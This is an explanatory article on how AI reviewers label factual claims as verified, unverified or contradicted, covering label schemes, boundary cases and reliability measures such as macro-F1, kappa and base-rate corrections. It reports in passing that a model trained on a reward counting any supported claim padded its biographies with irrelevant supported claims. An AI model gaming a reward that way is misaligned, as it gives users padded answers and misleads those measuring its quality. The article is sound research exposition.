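# How reliable are AI reviewers that label claims as verified, unverified or contradicted?

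## How does an AI reviewer put a label on a claim?

An AI reviewer is a language model, used alone or within a larger program, that reads a factual claim and some evidence, then labels the claim. The label is *verified* if the evidence establishes the claim, *contradicted* if the evidence establishes something incompatible with it, and *unverified* if the evidence does neither. Researchers often call these outcomes *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*. The claims usually come from other language models, which can write fluently even when they are wrong.

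Developers use AI reviewers largely because human checking is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims from language models' answers. Three professional annotators judged every claim from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim.

### Origins of the labels

The labels are older than today's language models. A series of contests in the 2000s, called Recognizing Textual Entailment, gave programs a short text and a hypothesis and asked whether the text implied the hypothesis, yes or no. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) pointed out that a "no" could mean either that the text ruled the hypothesis out or that it left the matter open. To separate these cases, an optional task in the 2007 contest allowed yes, no and unknown. Voorhees analysed twelve sets of answers, which together caught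 only 12% of the contradictions. The next contest still adopted the scheme, according to the organisers' page at Stanford NLP. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) later supplied sentence pairs, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

In these exercises the program always received the text it had to judge against. In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the program had to find the relevant Wikipedia sentences itself before choosing a label. Human annotators wrote 185,445 single-sentence claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. The best program that Thorne and colleagues built reached 31.87% accuracy when a label of supported or refuted counted only with the right evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to long text written by language models. Min and colleagues asked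 three commercial systems for short biographies, broke each biography into small statements, and counted the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

### Why reviewers work claim by claim

Longer answers mix right and wrong statements, so a single label can't describe the whole answer. Even single sentences can be mixed. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported material. A reviewer that grades whole sentences must either fail a sentence for one error or label it "partly supported", and annotators tend to disagree about what counts as partial. A reviewer can avoid that choice by labelling atomic claims, which are statements with a single proposition that can be checked on its own. The answers that Niwa and colleagues collected contained 11 claims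 on average, and about one in five of the claims that the evidence could settle was wrong.

Claim labels have several uses besides scoring, and some products show them to users as warnings. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, an undated help page, describes a button that runs a Google search on the statements in a Gemini answer and colours them. Green means that the search found similar content. Orange means that it found content likely to differ or found nothing relevant, so users cannot tell from the colour whether a statement is contradicted or merely unverified. Arena (2026), a site for comparing chatbots, has experimented with having several models check each claim and showing users where the models agree, along with a percentage for how likely the claim is to be accurate. Such displays may or may not help in a given product. Microsoft's *Google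 Gemini*, a design note on the coloured highlights, cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with users.

Labels can also determine what an AI learns in training. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, wanted a customer-support agent to learn from human operators' old replies without learning facts it could not look up. A reviewer checked 8,680 claims from 2,760 replies against the agent's knowledge base and tool records, and verified 74.8% of the claims. The verified claims became training targets, and the unverified ones went to editors and developers, who used them to find gaps in the documentation and tools.

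### From an answer to a score

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about a lighthouse and gets this reply (the lighthouse, the reply and the evidence are all invented):

> The Tallow Head lighthouse is well worth a visit. Ada Penrose designed it, and its lamp first shone in 1874. It opens to the public every day.

The program first splits the reply into atomic claims. A careful splitter drops "Well worth a visit" because it is an opinion that no evidence could settle. Claimify, the system Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, has a separate stage for this, in which a language model goes through the text sentence by sentence and keeps only what someone could check. The sentence about Penrose and the lamp contains two propositions, so it becomes two claims. How finely to split is partly convention. "California and New York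 implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly divides into two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson note that one could keep dividing until one reached "California exists".

Next, each claim has to make sense by itself. A search engine can't do much with "It opens to the public every day", so the program rewrites it as "The Tallow Head lighthouse opens to the public every day". Sometimes adding a name is not enough. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that replied "he was 25 years old" after a question about George Harrison's first solo album. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't tell the reader when, so the full claim has to mention the album's release. Claimify sets a sentence aside if its context leaves readers unable to agree on a meaning. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with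 any of the models that Metropolitansky and Larson tried. A mistake in splitting or rewriting can make the label wrong even if the reviewer reads the evidence correctly.

Then the program gathers evidence. In the procedure of Niwa and colleagues, a language model turned each claim into a keyword query, a search engine returned the top 30 results, and the program kept up to ten pages from a list of approved domains. The reviewer receives the claim, the evidence and a definition of each label. It may also need a date, since opening hours change, as do the answers to 46% of the questions in that test set. Niwa and colleagues call this date the reference time and judge each claim as of that day. For the lighthouse, with a reference time of June 2026, the result might look like this:

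| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp of the Tallow Head lighthouse first shone in 1874. | Harbour trust's history page: "Keepers lit the lamp for the first time on 3 March 1874." | Verified |
| Ada Penrose designed the Tallow Head lighthouse. | County archive: "Penrose worked as an engineer on this coast from 1868 to 1880." No page names the designer. | Unverified |
| The Tallow Head lighthouse opens to the public every day. | Visitor page, June 2026: "Open Saturdays and Sundays only, April to October." | Contradicted |

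The archive entry makes the claim about Penrose more plausible but doesn't establish it, though a more lenient reviewer might have accepted it. The boundary between labels depends on how each scheme defines them. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a label for irrelevant claims, while *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines contradicted and unverified into a single label, "not attributable".

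Many AI reviewers return a reason or a quoted passage with the label so that a person can check the basis for it. The organisers of the 2007 contest asked for reasons because they thought people would be unlikely to trust a system that gave none. However, Voorhees found that programs reached correct decisions by faulty reasoning "uncomfortably often".

The last step is to turn the labels into a score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives the common formula. If an answer contains T claims and the reviewer verifies S of them, its precision is P = S/T. The lighthouse reply scores 1/3. The claims about Penrose and the opening hours lower the score equally, so the score doesn't show which was contradicted. An answer with only one claim would have a precision of 1 if that claim were verified, so many researchers also measure quantity with R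 = min(1, S/K), where K is a fixed number of facts expected from a full answer. They report the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R), as F1@K. Amatya and colleagues set K at 20 for biographies. With the same K, the lighthouse reply has an R of 0.05 and an F1@20 of about 0.09.

When the score becomes a training reward, these choices shape what the model learns to write. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two existing rewards. One is based on the share of supported claims, with extra terms for detail and relevance; the other is all-or-nothing and penalises any factual inconsistency. The relevance term discourages claims that are supported but irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with a reward that counted any supported claim as correct, 36% of the biographies it wrote contained such claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4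 to 15 percentage points for every method that answered at length. The training recipe in *Thomson* (2026) extracts the claims once and uses the same list for a factuality reward and a relevance reward.

Stoianov and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and quantity. When they rewarded their support agent only for covering the verified operator claims, another model flagged 76.7% of its text answers for unsupported statements or broken response rules. Rewarding only precision lowered that share to 24.8%, but it also lowered the share of cases in which the agent met the customer's need from 86.8% to 61.8%. The core of their final reward is p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision against the evidence that the agent retrieved and c is, roughly, the share of verified operator claims that the answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers none of these claims still earns 0.3, while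 unsupported content lowers the whole product. With this reward and some additional bonuses and penalties, 8.6% of text answers were flagged, compared with 13.6% for an agent trained to imitate a stronger model.

### Evidence supplied, searched for, or absent

AI reviewers work in three settings, and a label means something different in each. In the first, the evidence comes with the claim, as when a reviewer checks a summary against the original article or an AI agent's report against the log of what the agent did. In the second, the reviewer must search for evidence. SAFE and VeriScore, two widely used pipelines, run web searches for each claim. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact skips some searches based on a preliminary check, and it reads longer chunks of documents because search snippets can contain too little information. In the third, the reviewer has no evidence to consult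 and relies on what the model learned in training.

Niwa and colleagues ran six models through all three settings on the same claims. Their measure, macro-F1, averages performance over the three labels; a perfect reviewer scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.31. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 when they had only the claim and their memory, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when they also had the passage that the human annotators had relied on. With extracts from up to ten candidate pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, were about as good at picking a passage out of several pages as out of one, while all four smaller open models did worse with several, one of them by a wide margin. The scores with extracts overstate how well a working system would do, because the extracts always included the annotators' passage and a live search may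 miss it.

Relying on memory can also bias a reviewer's score in one direction. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT review biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Without evidence, ChatGPT estimated that 82% of the statements were supported, while human annotators had found that 42.5% were. When it was given Wikipedia passages, its estimate dropped to 48%. Those models are long out of date and the size of the error may not carry over to newer ones, but a reviewer without evidence still has nothing to check a plausible falsehood against.

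### Supported by a source, or true?

A verified label means that particular evidence supports a claim. If the harbour trust's history page had the wrong year for the lighthouse, the claim about 1874 would be false and the label would still be correct. Rashkin and colleagues build this distinction into their definition, which asks whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the claim. They leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. Min and colleagues likewise ask whether a source that readers trust supports the claim, and do not try to settle whether the claim is universally true.

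*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains that an answer may be correct without support from the sources at hand, or faithful to a source that is itself wrong. The customer-support replies illustrate the first case. About half of the operators' unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete on the agent's side. An operator with fuller access could have been right, but the reviewer was still right to withhold the verified label.

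Unreliable sources are the more worrying case, because a reviewer that checks an assistant's statement against the page it cites could verify a falsehood from that page without misreading it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat assistants with web search on 100 claims about misinformation-prone topics. GPT-4o cited disinformation sites in 14% of its chats and GPT-5 in 15%, compared with about 4% for Perplexity and Qwen Chat. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited around 130 such sources, about three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

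Designers can guard against this by deciding in advance which sources count. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from 1,397 domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies, and excluded two fact-checking sites whose articles might reveal the verdict. With a strict list, some true claims will stay unverified because no accepted source supports them.

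## What separates a contradicted claim from an unverified one?

A claim is contradicted if the evidence establishes something incompatible with it, and unverified if the evidence establishes neither the claim nor anything incompatible with it. Some schemes have a fourth label, conflicting evidence, for when the evidence materially supports both the claim and its negation. The table illustrates all four labels with one claim about a fictional rope-maker, "The company was founded in 1850", where c is the claim and not-c is its negation.

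| Evidence | What it establishes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Company history: "The partners signed the founding deed in May 1850." | c | Verified |
| Company history: "The partners signed the founding deed in May 1920." | not-c | Contradicted |
| Trade directory: "The company makes rope and employs 300 people." | Neither | Unverified |
| Company history: "The partners signed the founding deed in May 1850." Town archive: "The partners founded the company in 1862." | Material support for both | Conflicting evidence |

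The second passage contradicts the claim even though it doesn't contain the words "not in 1850". A company has only one founding year, so 1920 rules out 1850. Many other properties can have more than one value. Under the guidelines that Thorne and colleagues used for FEVER, a different value refutes a claim only if the property can have just one value, as with a place of birth. Someone can have several jobs, so a Wikipedia article that introduces a person as an actor doesn't refute the claim that the person was a lawyer.

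Conflicting evidence can also leave a claim undecided. Xu (2026) explains in *Cherry-pick Override* that further searching can in principle settle an unverified claim, whereas in a conflict no evidence was missing. In Xu's example, the evidence refuted the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Not every disagreement counts as a conflict, since a newer or more reliable source can sometimes settle the matter.

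### When the evidence is silent

The most common mistake is to mark a claim as contradicted when the source doesn't address it. The trade directory doesn't mention a founding year, but a careless reviewer might mark the claim of 1850 as contradicted because nothing in the directory supports it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had to guard against this. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used another model, GPT-4.1 nano, to check claims from the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites.

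One reviewer prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence states something logically incompatible with the claim. A claim about something the evidence doesn't mention must be labelled "insufficient". The prompt's example is a claim that a school dates from 1920. A source that gives the date as 1850 refutes the claim, while one that only places the school in Paris and mentions its art programmes is insufficient.

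Saeed and Razniewski also added a program that searches the reviewer's explanation for phrases such as "does not mention" or "not specified", and changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the labels that were initially "refuted". Because the program looks only at wording, it could also undo a correct label, for example if the reviewer wrote that a page "does not mention 1920 and gives 1850 instead". Even with these safeguards, a human auditor disputed "refuted" more often than any other label.

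People also confuse the two labels. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to SciHal, a contest on checking claims from AI research assistants. When information in a claim was missing from the reference, the contest's annotators sometimes chose "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", even when they gave almost the same reason. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, collected 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. They noted that many of these organisations call a claim false when no supporting evidence exists, and asked their own annotators to choose "not enough evidence" instead.

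When nothing in the evidence supports a positive answer, *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a negative answer is justified only if the evidence covers everything the question asks about and is complete for the scope it covers. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the listed titles does. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 search results, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer remains unknown. The models tested in the paper often treated partial lists as complete. A complete log of an AI agent's work can meet both conditions, so a command's absence from the log may contradict the agent's report that it ran the command.

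Web searches almost never meet this condition, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues accept a looser one. Their annotators may refute a claim if they would almost certainly have found evidence for it had it been true. One claim was that the Reserve Bank of India had announced a ban on ₹2,000 notes and the introduction of ₹1,000 notes. The annotator established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website, found no such announcement there, and refuted the claim. Another claim was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. A search found no earlier one, but records of one might never have been put online, so the label was "not enough evidence". Under the rule in *LLMpedia*, both claims would be labelled "insufficient".

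### How the label schemes compare

Researchers divide the possible results of checking a claim in different ways. Thorne and colleagues use three labels, and SciHal uses three with different names. The reviewer prompt in *ElementCheck* also has three, but it puts conflicting evidence under "not enough evidence". Schlichtkrull and colleagues give conflicting evidence its own label. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the sentences of an answer with a supplied document. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks legal claims against the passages that an AI assistant cites for them.

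| Scheme | Establishes the claim | Establishes something incompatible | Establishes neither | Supports both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Thorne and colleagues) | Supported | Refuted | Not enough info | No separate label |
| SciHal, as described by Schopf and colleagues | Entailment | Contradiction | Unverifiable | No separate label |
| *ElementCheck* | Support | Refute | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
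| AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull and colleagues) | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
| ContextCheck (Yin and colleagues) | Attributable | Contradicted | Not attributable | No separate label |
| GANDR (Qian and colleagues) | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported, or partial if the passage supports part of the claim | No separate label |
| Binary labels (Seo and colleagues) | Attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | No separate label |

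GANDR has one more label, "miscited", for a claim that cites the wrong legal rule. Labels with similar names can also differ in meaning. For example, "not attributable" includes contradicted claims in the binary scheme but not in ContextCheck.

Schemes with the same labels can lead to different verdicts on the same claim, such as "Shakira is Canadian". FEVER advised annotators to choose "not enough info" if their evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because that doesn't rule out dual citizenship. Refuting the claim would take more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. AVeriTeC allows "refuted", because so much information about Shakira is available and none of it connects her to Canada.

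Andreas Vlachos is an author of both papers, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. FEVER annotators had to judge whether particular Wikipedia sentences gave them strong reason to believe a claim was true or false, leaving aside their own knowledge of the world. AVeriTeC annotators could also consider how likely the claim was, given everything the search had found or failed to find. For example, if 33% of a group had received a vaccine by 31 January, they could reject a claim that 50% had received it by 1 February, even though such a jump is logically possible. Either standard is defensible, but a reviewer that follows one and is scored against the other will be marked wrong on some claims whose evidence it has read correctly.

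The unverified label also covers two different situations. The reviewer may have found nothing relevant, or it may have found evidence on the right subject that falls short. SciHal's more detailed labels separate "unrelated and unverifiable" from "related but unverifiable", but most schemes don't. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, warn that how researchers construct unverified examples determines what a reviewer learns from them. FEVER has no annotated evidence for its "not enough info" claims, so Thorne and colleagues paired these claims in their training data with either a sentence from a closely matching page or a random Wikipedia sentence. A model can reject a random sentence just by noticing that it's on the wrong topic. Qiu and colleagues found that models trained on examples with such shortcuts failed to recognise when related evidence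 was insufficient.

### What merging the labels hides

Many factuality scores count a claim as either supported or not supported. According to Saeed and Razniewski, FActScore and the newer VeriFastScore do this, while VeriScore keeps three labels. In their random sample of GPT-5 mini articles on subjects with Wikipedia pages, the reviewer found 68.4% of claims supported, 30.5% insufficient and 1.2% refuted. A binary score would count nearly a third of the claims as unsupported, which readers could easily take to mean they were false.

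The merged score would also hide why the results changed from one subject to another. The models began with an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on. The supported share of GPT-5 mini's claims fell from 84.6% two links from the start to 56.0% six links away. The refuted share was about 1% at both distances, while the insufficient share rose from 14.4% to 43.0%. Over the same distance, the share of sampled subjects with a Wikipedia page fell from 92% to 51%.

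Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the evidence became thinner and the articles did not become less accurate. The labels fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because there may be no page that contradicts a false claim about an obscure subject. Invented people are an extreme case. The prompt includes nonexistent entities among the types of error that the reviewer must choose from when it classifies a refuted claim. But nobody is likely to have published a page denying that an invented person exists, so the rule about silence would usually lead the reviewer to label claims about that person "insufficient".

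Leaving unverified claims out of the score creates a different problem, because a model could then score well by writing mostly about things that nobody has documented. Saeed and Razniewski define precision as supported/(supported + refuted), which comes to 97.1% for the same sample when averaged across articles. The lighthouse reply, which scored 1/3 when all its claims counted, would score 1/2 with their formula. Reporting the share of claims with each label avoids both problems.

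Some users don't need the distinction at first. For example, a lawyer who needs a sound citation for every claim must reject both unverified and contradicted claims. Qian and colleagues found that GANDR was much better at flagging poorly supported claims than at choosing among its four labels. The distinction becomes important when the lawyer decides what to do next, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, whereas an unverified one may only need a better source.

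### Boundary cases

**Half-right claims.** Splitting an answer into atomic claims removes many mixed cases, but some claims have parts too closely connected to separate. When one part of such a claim lacks evidence, Schlichtkrull and colleagues label the whole claim "refuted" if the other part is refuted and "not enough evidence" if the other part is supported. For "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies", annotators judge whether her support for the subsidies explains her record and don't label either half separately.

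The *ElementCheck* prompt is less clear, because a claim with one contradicted part and one unverifiable part fits two of its definitions. It defines a claim as refuted if search results contradict any part and no result supports that part, but as "not enough evidence" if any part can't be verified. GANDR labels incomplete support "partial". It gave this label to a claim that either party may terminate a contract for material breach, because the cited clause mentioned breach but did not specify "either party". Under the *LLMpedia* prompt, evidence that addresses only part of a claim is "insufficient".

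Definitions differ on whether one wrong detail is enough to refute a claim. Suppose a claim is that two brothers founded the rope-maker in 1850, but the evidence shows they were cousins. Under the *ElementCheck* definition, the whole claim is refuted. *OpenFC* (2026) tells the reviewer to consider the claim's "core content" and to refute it if it is materially false in a key respect. Under this rule, the label depends on whether the family relationship matters, which may be obvious in a biography of the founders but debatable in a list of old companies.

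Annotators can be even more lenient about missing details. Schopf and colleagues thought SciHal's annotators often accepted a claim if its general meaning matched the reference, even when the reference omitted minor details. When they told the model DeepSeek-R1 to split claims into parts before labelling them, its score fell from 0.49 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The model tended to mark down a whole claim for one unsupported detail.

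Numbers can also be ambiguous. Under the FEVER guidelines, the claim that someone won three Academy Awards is true if they won five. A reviewer that takes "three" to mean "exactly three" would label the same claim contradicted.

A claim can be true and still mislead. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" is misleading if she has always run unopposed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues label such a claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" because it is technically true but leaves out important context. A reviewer that asks only whether the evidence establishes the statement would verify it. So would a reviewer that reserves the conflicting label for evidence on both sides, because nothing here suggests that Alice ever lost. The AVeriTeC label therefore covers both disagreement between sources and misleading omission. Xu notes that Schlichtkrull and colleagues report how well annotators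 agreed overall but not for this label, so it is unclear how consistently people apply it.

**Opinions and vague claims.** Schlichtkrull and colleagues exclude opinions such as "cannabis should be legalized", but keep factual claims, such as that legalisation has reduced opioid deaths. They also let annotators mark disputed claims such as "Ohio is the best state" as too vague. FEVER annotators flagged claims containing words such as "many" or "famous" as ambiguous, and Thorne and colleagues removed 6.63% of the claims for vagueness or ambiguity. *OpenFC* keeps claims that are too vague to check and labels them "not enough information".

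Yin and colleagues check whether an answer is faithful to a document, so they treat opinions as possible errors. If a summary adds that a decision was "a wise and fair move" and the document contains no such judgement, they count it as a hallucination. A reader can spot the addition without knowing whether the decision was wise.

The FEVER guidelines mostly ignore tense, so a page that says Frank Sinatra "was" a singer supports the claim that he "is" a musician. If the claim names a date, though, the date counts. The guidelines reject "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" because he was dead by then. A reviewer that judges every claim as of a reference time, as Niwa and colleagues require, might reasonably decide that the Sinatra claim is not supported.

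Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow a claim to be labelled conflicting if it omits a recent change. If Alice used to oppose industrial subsidies but now supports them, "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" may get that label, although it would be verified if judged only as of today. A claim about a whole period is easier to label because one exception refutes it. "Poland has had no terror attacks" is refuted because some occurred after 2015, even though the evidence showed none before then.

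Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators use facts about a claim's publication as evidence. For example, one claim published in September 2020 said that aliens made contact with Earth in March 2021, so the publication date alone refutes it. Annotators can also mark a story from *The Onion* as refuted by establishing that the site publishes satire. Fact-checkers had identified a satirical source for 1.8% to 3.6% of the claims, depending on the part of the collection.

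Rejecting a story because *The Onion* published it is a judgement about likelihood, since a joke could happen to be true. A reviewer that follows the *LLMpedia* rule should return "insufficient" unless it finds a statement incompatible with the story. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that accepts a "refuted" verdict only if the reviewer has also marked at least one passage as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. This system might also return "insufficient", because a page that describes *The Onion* as satire may not mention the story. To mark such a page as refuting, the reviewer would have to treat information about the publisher as evidence against the claim.

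## How is a reviewer's reliability measured?

Researchers compare a reviewer's labels with reference labels for the same claims, usually made by human annotators. The measured reliability depends heavily on how they summarise the comparison. For example, a reviewer can agree with the annotators on nine claims in ten and still be wrong about nearly half of the claims it calls contradicted.

This table shows an invented reviewer with that problem. The correct label is verified for 1,600 of the 2,000 claims, unverified for 300 and contradicted for 100. Each row shows how the reviewer labelled the claims that share a correct label.

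| Reference label | Labelled verified | Labelled unverified | Labelled contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1,504 | 64 | 32 | 1,600 |
| Unverified | 45 | 231 | 24 | 300 |
| Contradicted | 10 | 15 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 1,559 | 310 | 131 | 2,000 |

### The common measures

All the usual scores come from such a table.

| Measure | Formula | Invented reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels ÷ all claims | 1,810/2,000 = 90.5% |
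| Precision of a label | Claims that deserve the label and received it ÷ claims that received it | Contradicted: 75/131 = 57% |
| Recall of a label | Claims that deserve the label and received it ÷ claims that deserve it | Contradicted: 75/100 = 75% |
| F1 of a label | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | Contradicted: 0.65 |
| Macro-F1 | Mean of the labels' F1 scores | (0.95 + 0.76 + 0.65)/3 = 0.79 |
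| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the labels' recalls | (94% + 77% + 75%)/3 = 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) | (0.905 − 0.650)/(1 − 0.650) = 0.73 |

In the formula for kappa, p_o is the accuracy and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. p_e equals the share of claims that deserve each label times the share that received it, summed over the three labels. Here, p_e is 0.80 × 0.7795 + 0.15 × 0.155 + 0.05 × 0.0655 = 0.650.

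Accuracy depends mostly on how a reviewer handles the most common label. A program that called every claim verified without reading it would be 80% accurate on these claims but would catch none of the contradicted ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a real example in which language models looked for faulty items in a grammar test. Each item was a pair of sentences, one of which was supposed to be better than the other. The models agreed with the majority of native speakers on about 94% to 95% of the pairs. However, a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs as faulty, while the speakers rejected the intended answer for 5.5%.

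A poor reviewer can score well on either precision or recall alone. It would have 100% precision for the "contradicted" label if it used that label only once, correctly, and 100% recall if it gave every claim that label. F1 combines the two measures, so a reader who sees only an F1 of 0.65 can't tell whether the reviewer raised too many false alarms or missed too much. Macro-F1 also averages over the labels, so a reader can't tell from the invented reviewer's respectable 0.79 that it is weak on contradicted claims.

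Balanced accuracy gives each label equal weight and ignores precision. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a reviewer that will compare models. They consider reviewers with two labels, such as "violates the rules" and "does not". If one model breaks the rules more often than another, the difference the reviewer measures will on average be the true difference multiplied by J, the sum of the two recalls minus 1. A reviewer with recalls of 90% and 70% has a J of 0.6, so on average it would measure a true difference of 10 percentage points as 6. With two labels, balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the reviewer with the highest balanced accuracy also preserves the most of the difference.

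That argument doesn't apply to every use of a judge. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A flagged 196 responses, including 63 of the violations. Judge B flagged 116, including 47 of the violations. Collot and colleagues call Judge A better, although Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. They are right when the judge is used to compare models. But if each flag became a warning to a user, 68% of Judge A's warnings and 59% of Judge B's would be false, so a product team might reasonably prefer Judge B.

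Kappa doesn't count agreement that chance would produce, so the program that calls everything verified scores 0. But kappa can fall sharply when nearly all claims deserve the same label. Suppose 98% of claims deserved verified and 1% deserved each of the other labels. With the same error rates as in the table, the invented reviewer's accuracy would rise to 94% while its kappa fell to 0.32. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports almost the same pattern among human annotators. On one type of edit they agreed 97.6% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.324 because nearly every answer was "same". The study had set its pass mark on raw agreement because a pass mark on kappa would have excluded its cleanest data.

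None of these scores distinguishes between labeling a contradicted claim "verified" and labeling it "unverified", though the first mistake is usually worse. The invented reviewer made the first mistake 10 times and the second 15 times. Only the full table shows these counts separately, so it is worth publishing.

### Why balanced test sets mislead

Test designers often want equal numbers of each label, because some labels are rare in a random sample. Collot and colleagues describe a balanced set as ideal for measuring a reviewer precisely, though hard to obtain. But scores from such a set may not predict how the reviewer will perform in ordinary use.

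Suppose the invented reviewer takes a test with 1,000 claims of each kind and makes mistakes at the same rates as before. It correctly labels 940 of the claims that deserve "verified", 770 of those that deserve "unverified" and 750 of those that deserve "contradicted". It also gives the label "contradicted" to 20 claims that deserve "verified" and 80 that deserve "unverified".

| Measure | Ordinary mix | Equal numbers |
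|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 82% |
| Precision of contradicted | 57% | 88% |
| Recall of contradicted | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 82% |

The same reviewer is less accurate on the balanced test, but its "contradicted" labels look far more trustworthy there. In the ordinary mix, 16 claims deserve "verified" for each one that deserves "contradicted". The reviewer mislabels only 2% of the claims that deserve "verified" as "contradicted", but 2% of 1,600 is 32 false alarms, against 75 correct "contradicted" labels. On the balanced test, the same 2% error rate produces 20 false alarms against 750 correct labels.

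Statisticians call the share of claims that deserve each label its base rate. The precision of "contradicted" depends on the base rates as follows:

precision = c × r ÷ (c × r + v × a + u × b)

Here c, v and u are the shares of claims that should be labeled contradicted, verified and unverified. The recall of contradicted is r, and a and b are the rates at which the reviewer wrongly applies that label to claims that should be labeled verified and unverified. For the ordinary mix, the precision is 0.05 × 0.75 ÷ (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.08) = 57%. If only 1% of claims should be labeled contradicted and 84% verified, the precision would drop to 21%.

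A balanced test is still useful for estimating a reviewer's error rates because it includes enough claims from the rare classes. Those error rates and a particular product's base rates can then be put into the formula to estimate how often a "contradicted" label is correct in that product. This works only if the product's claims in each class are about as hard as those in the test.

### Correcting a count of labels

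Sometimes a developer only wants to know how many of a model's claims are contradicted. The invented reviewer labels 131 claims as contradicted when only 100 are. Errors like this can be larger than the differences researchers want to measure. When Amatya and colleagues compared methods for making models more factual, switching to another reviewer changed the scores more than any of the methods did.

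If the reviewer's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove the bias. Let v, u and c now stand for the unknown numbers of claims that deserve each label. The reviewer's 1,559 "verified" labels came from 94% of the claims that deserve verified, 15% of those that deserve unverified and 10% of those that deserve contradicted. The other two totals have similar equations:

- 0.94v + 0.15u + 0.10c = 1,559
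- 0.04v + 0.77u + 0.15c = 310
- 0.02v + 0.08u + 0.75c = 131

The solution is v = 1,600, u = 300 and c = 100. To find it, the analyst inverts the table of error rates and multiplies the inverse by the reviewer's counts. The row of the inverse for contradicted claims gives c = 1.3639 × 131 − 0.1372 × 310 − 0.0232 × 1,559, which is 100 after rounding. The solution matches the true counts here because the error rates came from the same 2,000 claims. In practice, people label a small audit sample, and the analyst applies the error rates from that sample to a much larger batch.

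The two-label version comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect:

corrected share = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a reviewer marks a share p of a model's answers as correct, the true share of correct answers can be estimated as (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), where q₁ is the reviewer's recall on correct answers and q₀ is its recall on incorrect ones. The denominator is again J. When q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, the raw score p is too high for models whose true share of correct answers is below 75% and too low for models above that.

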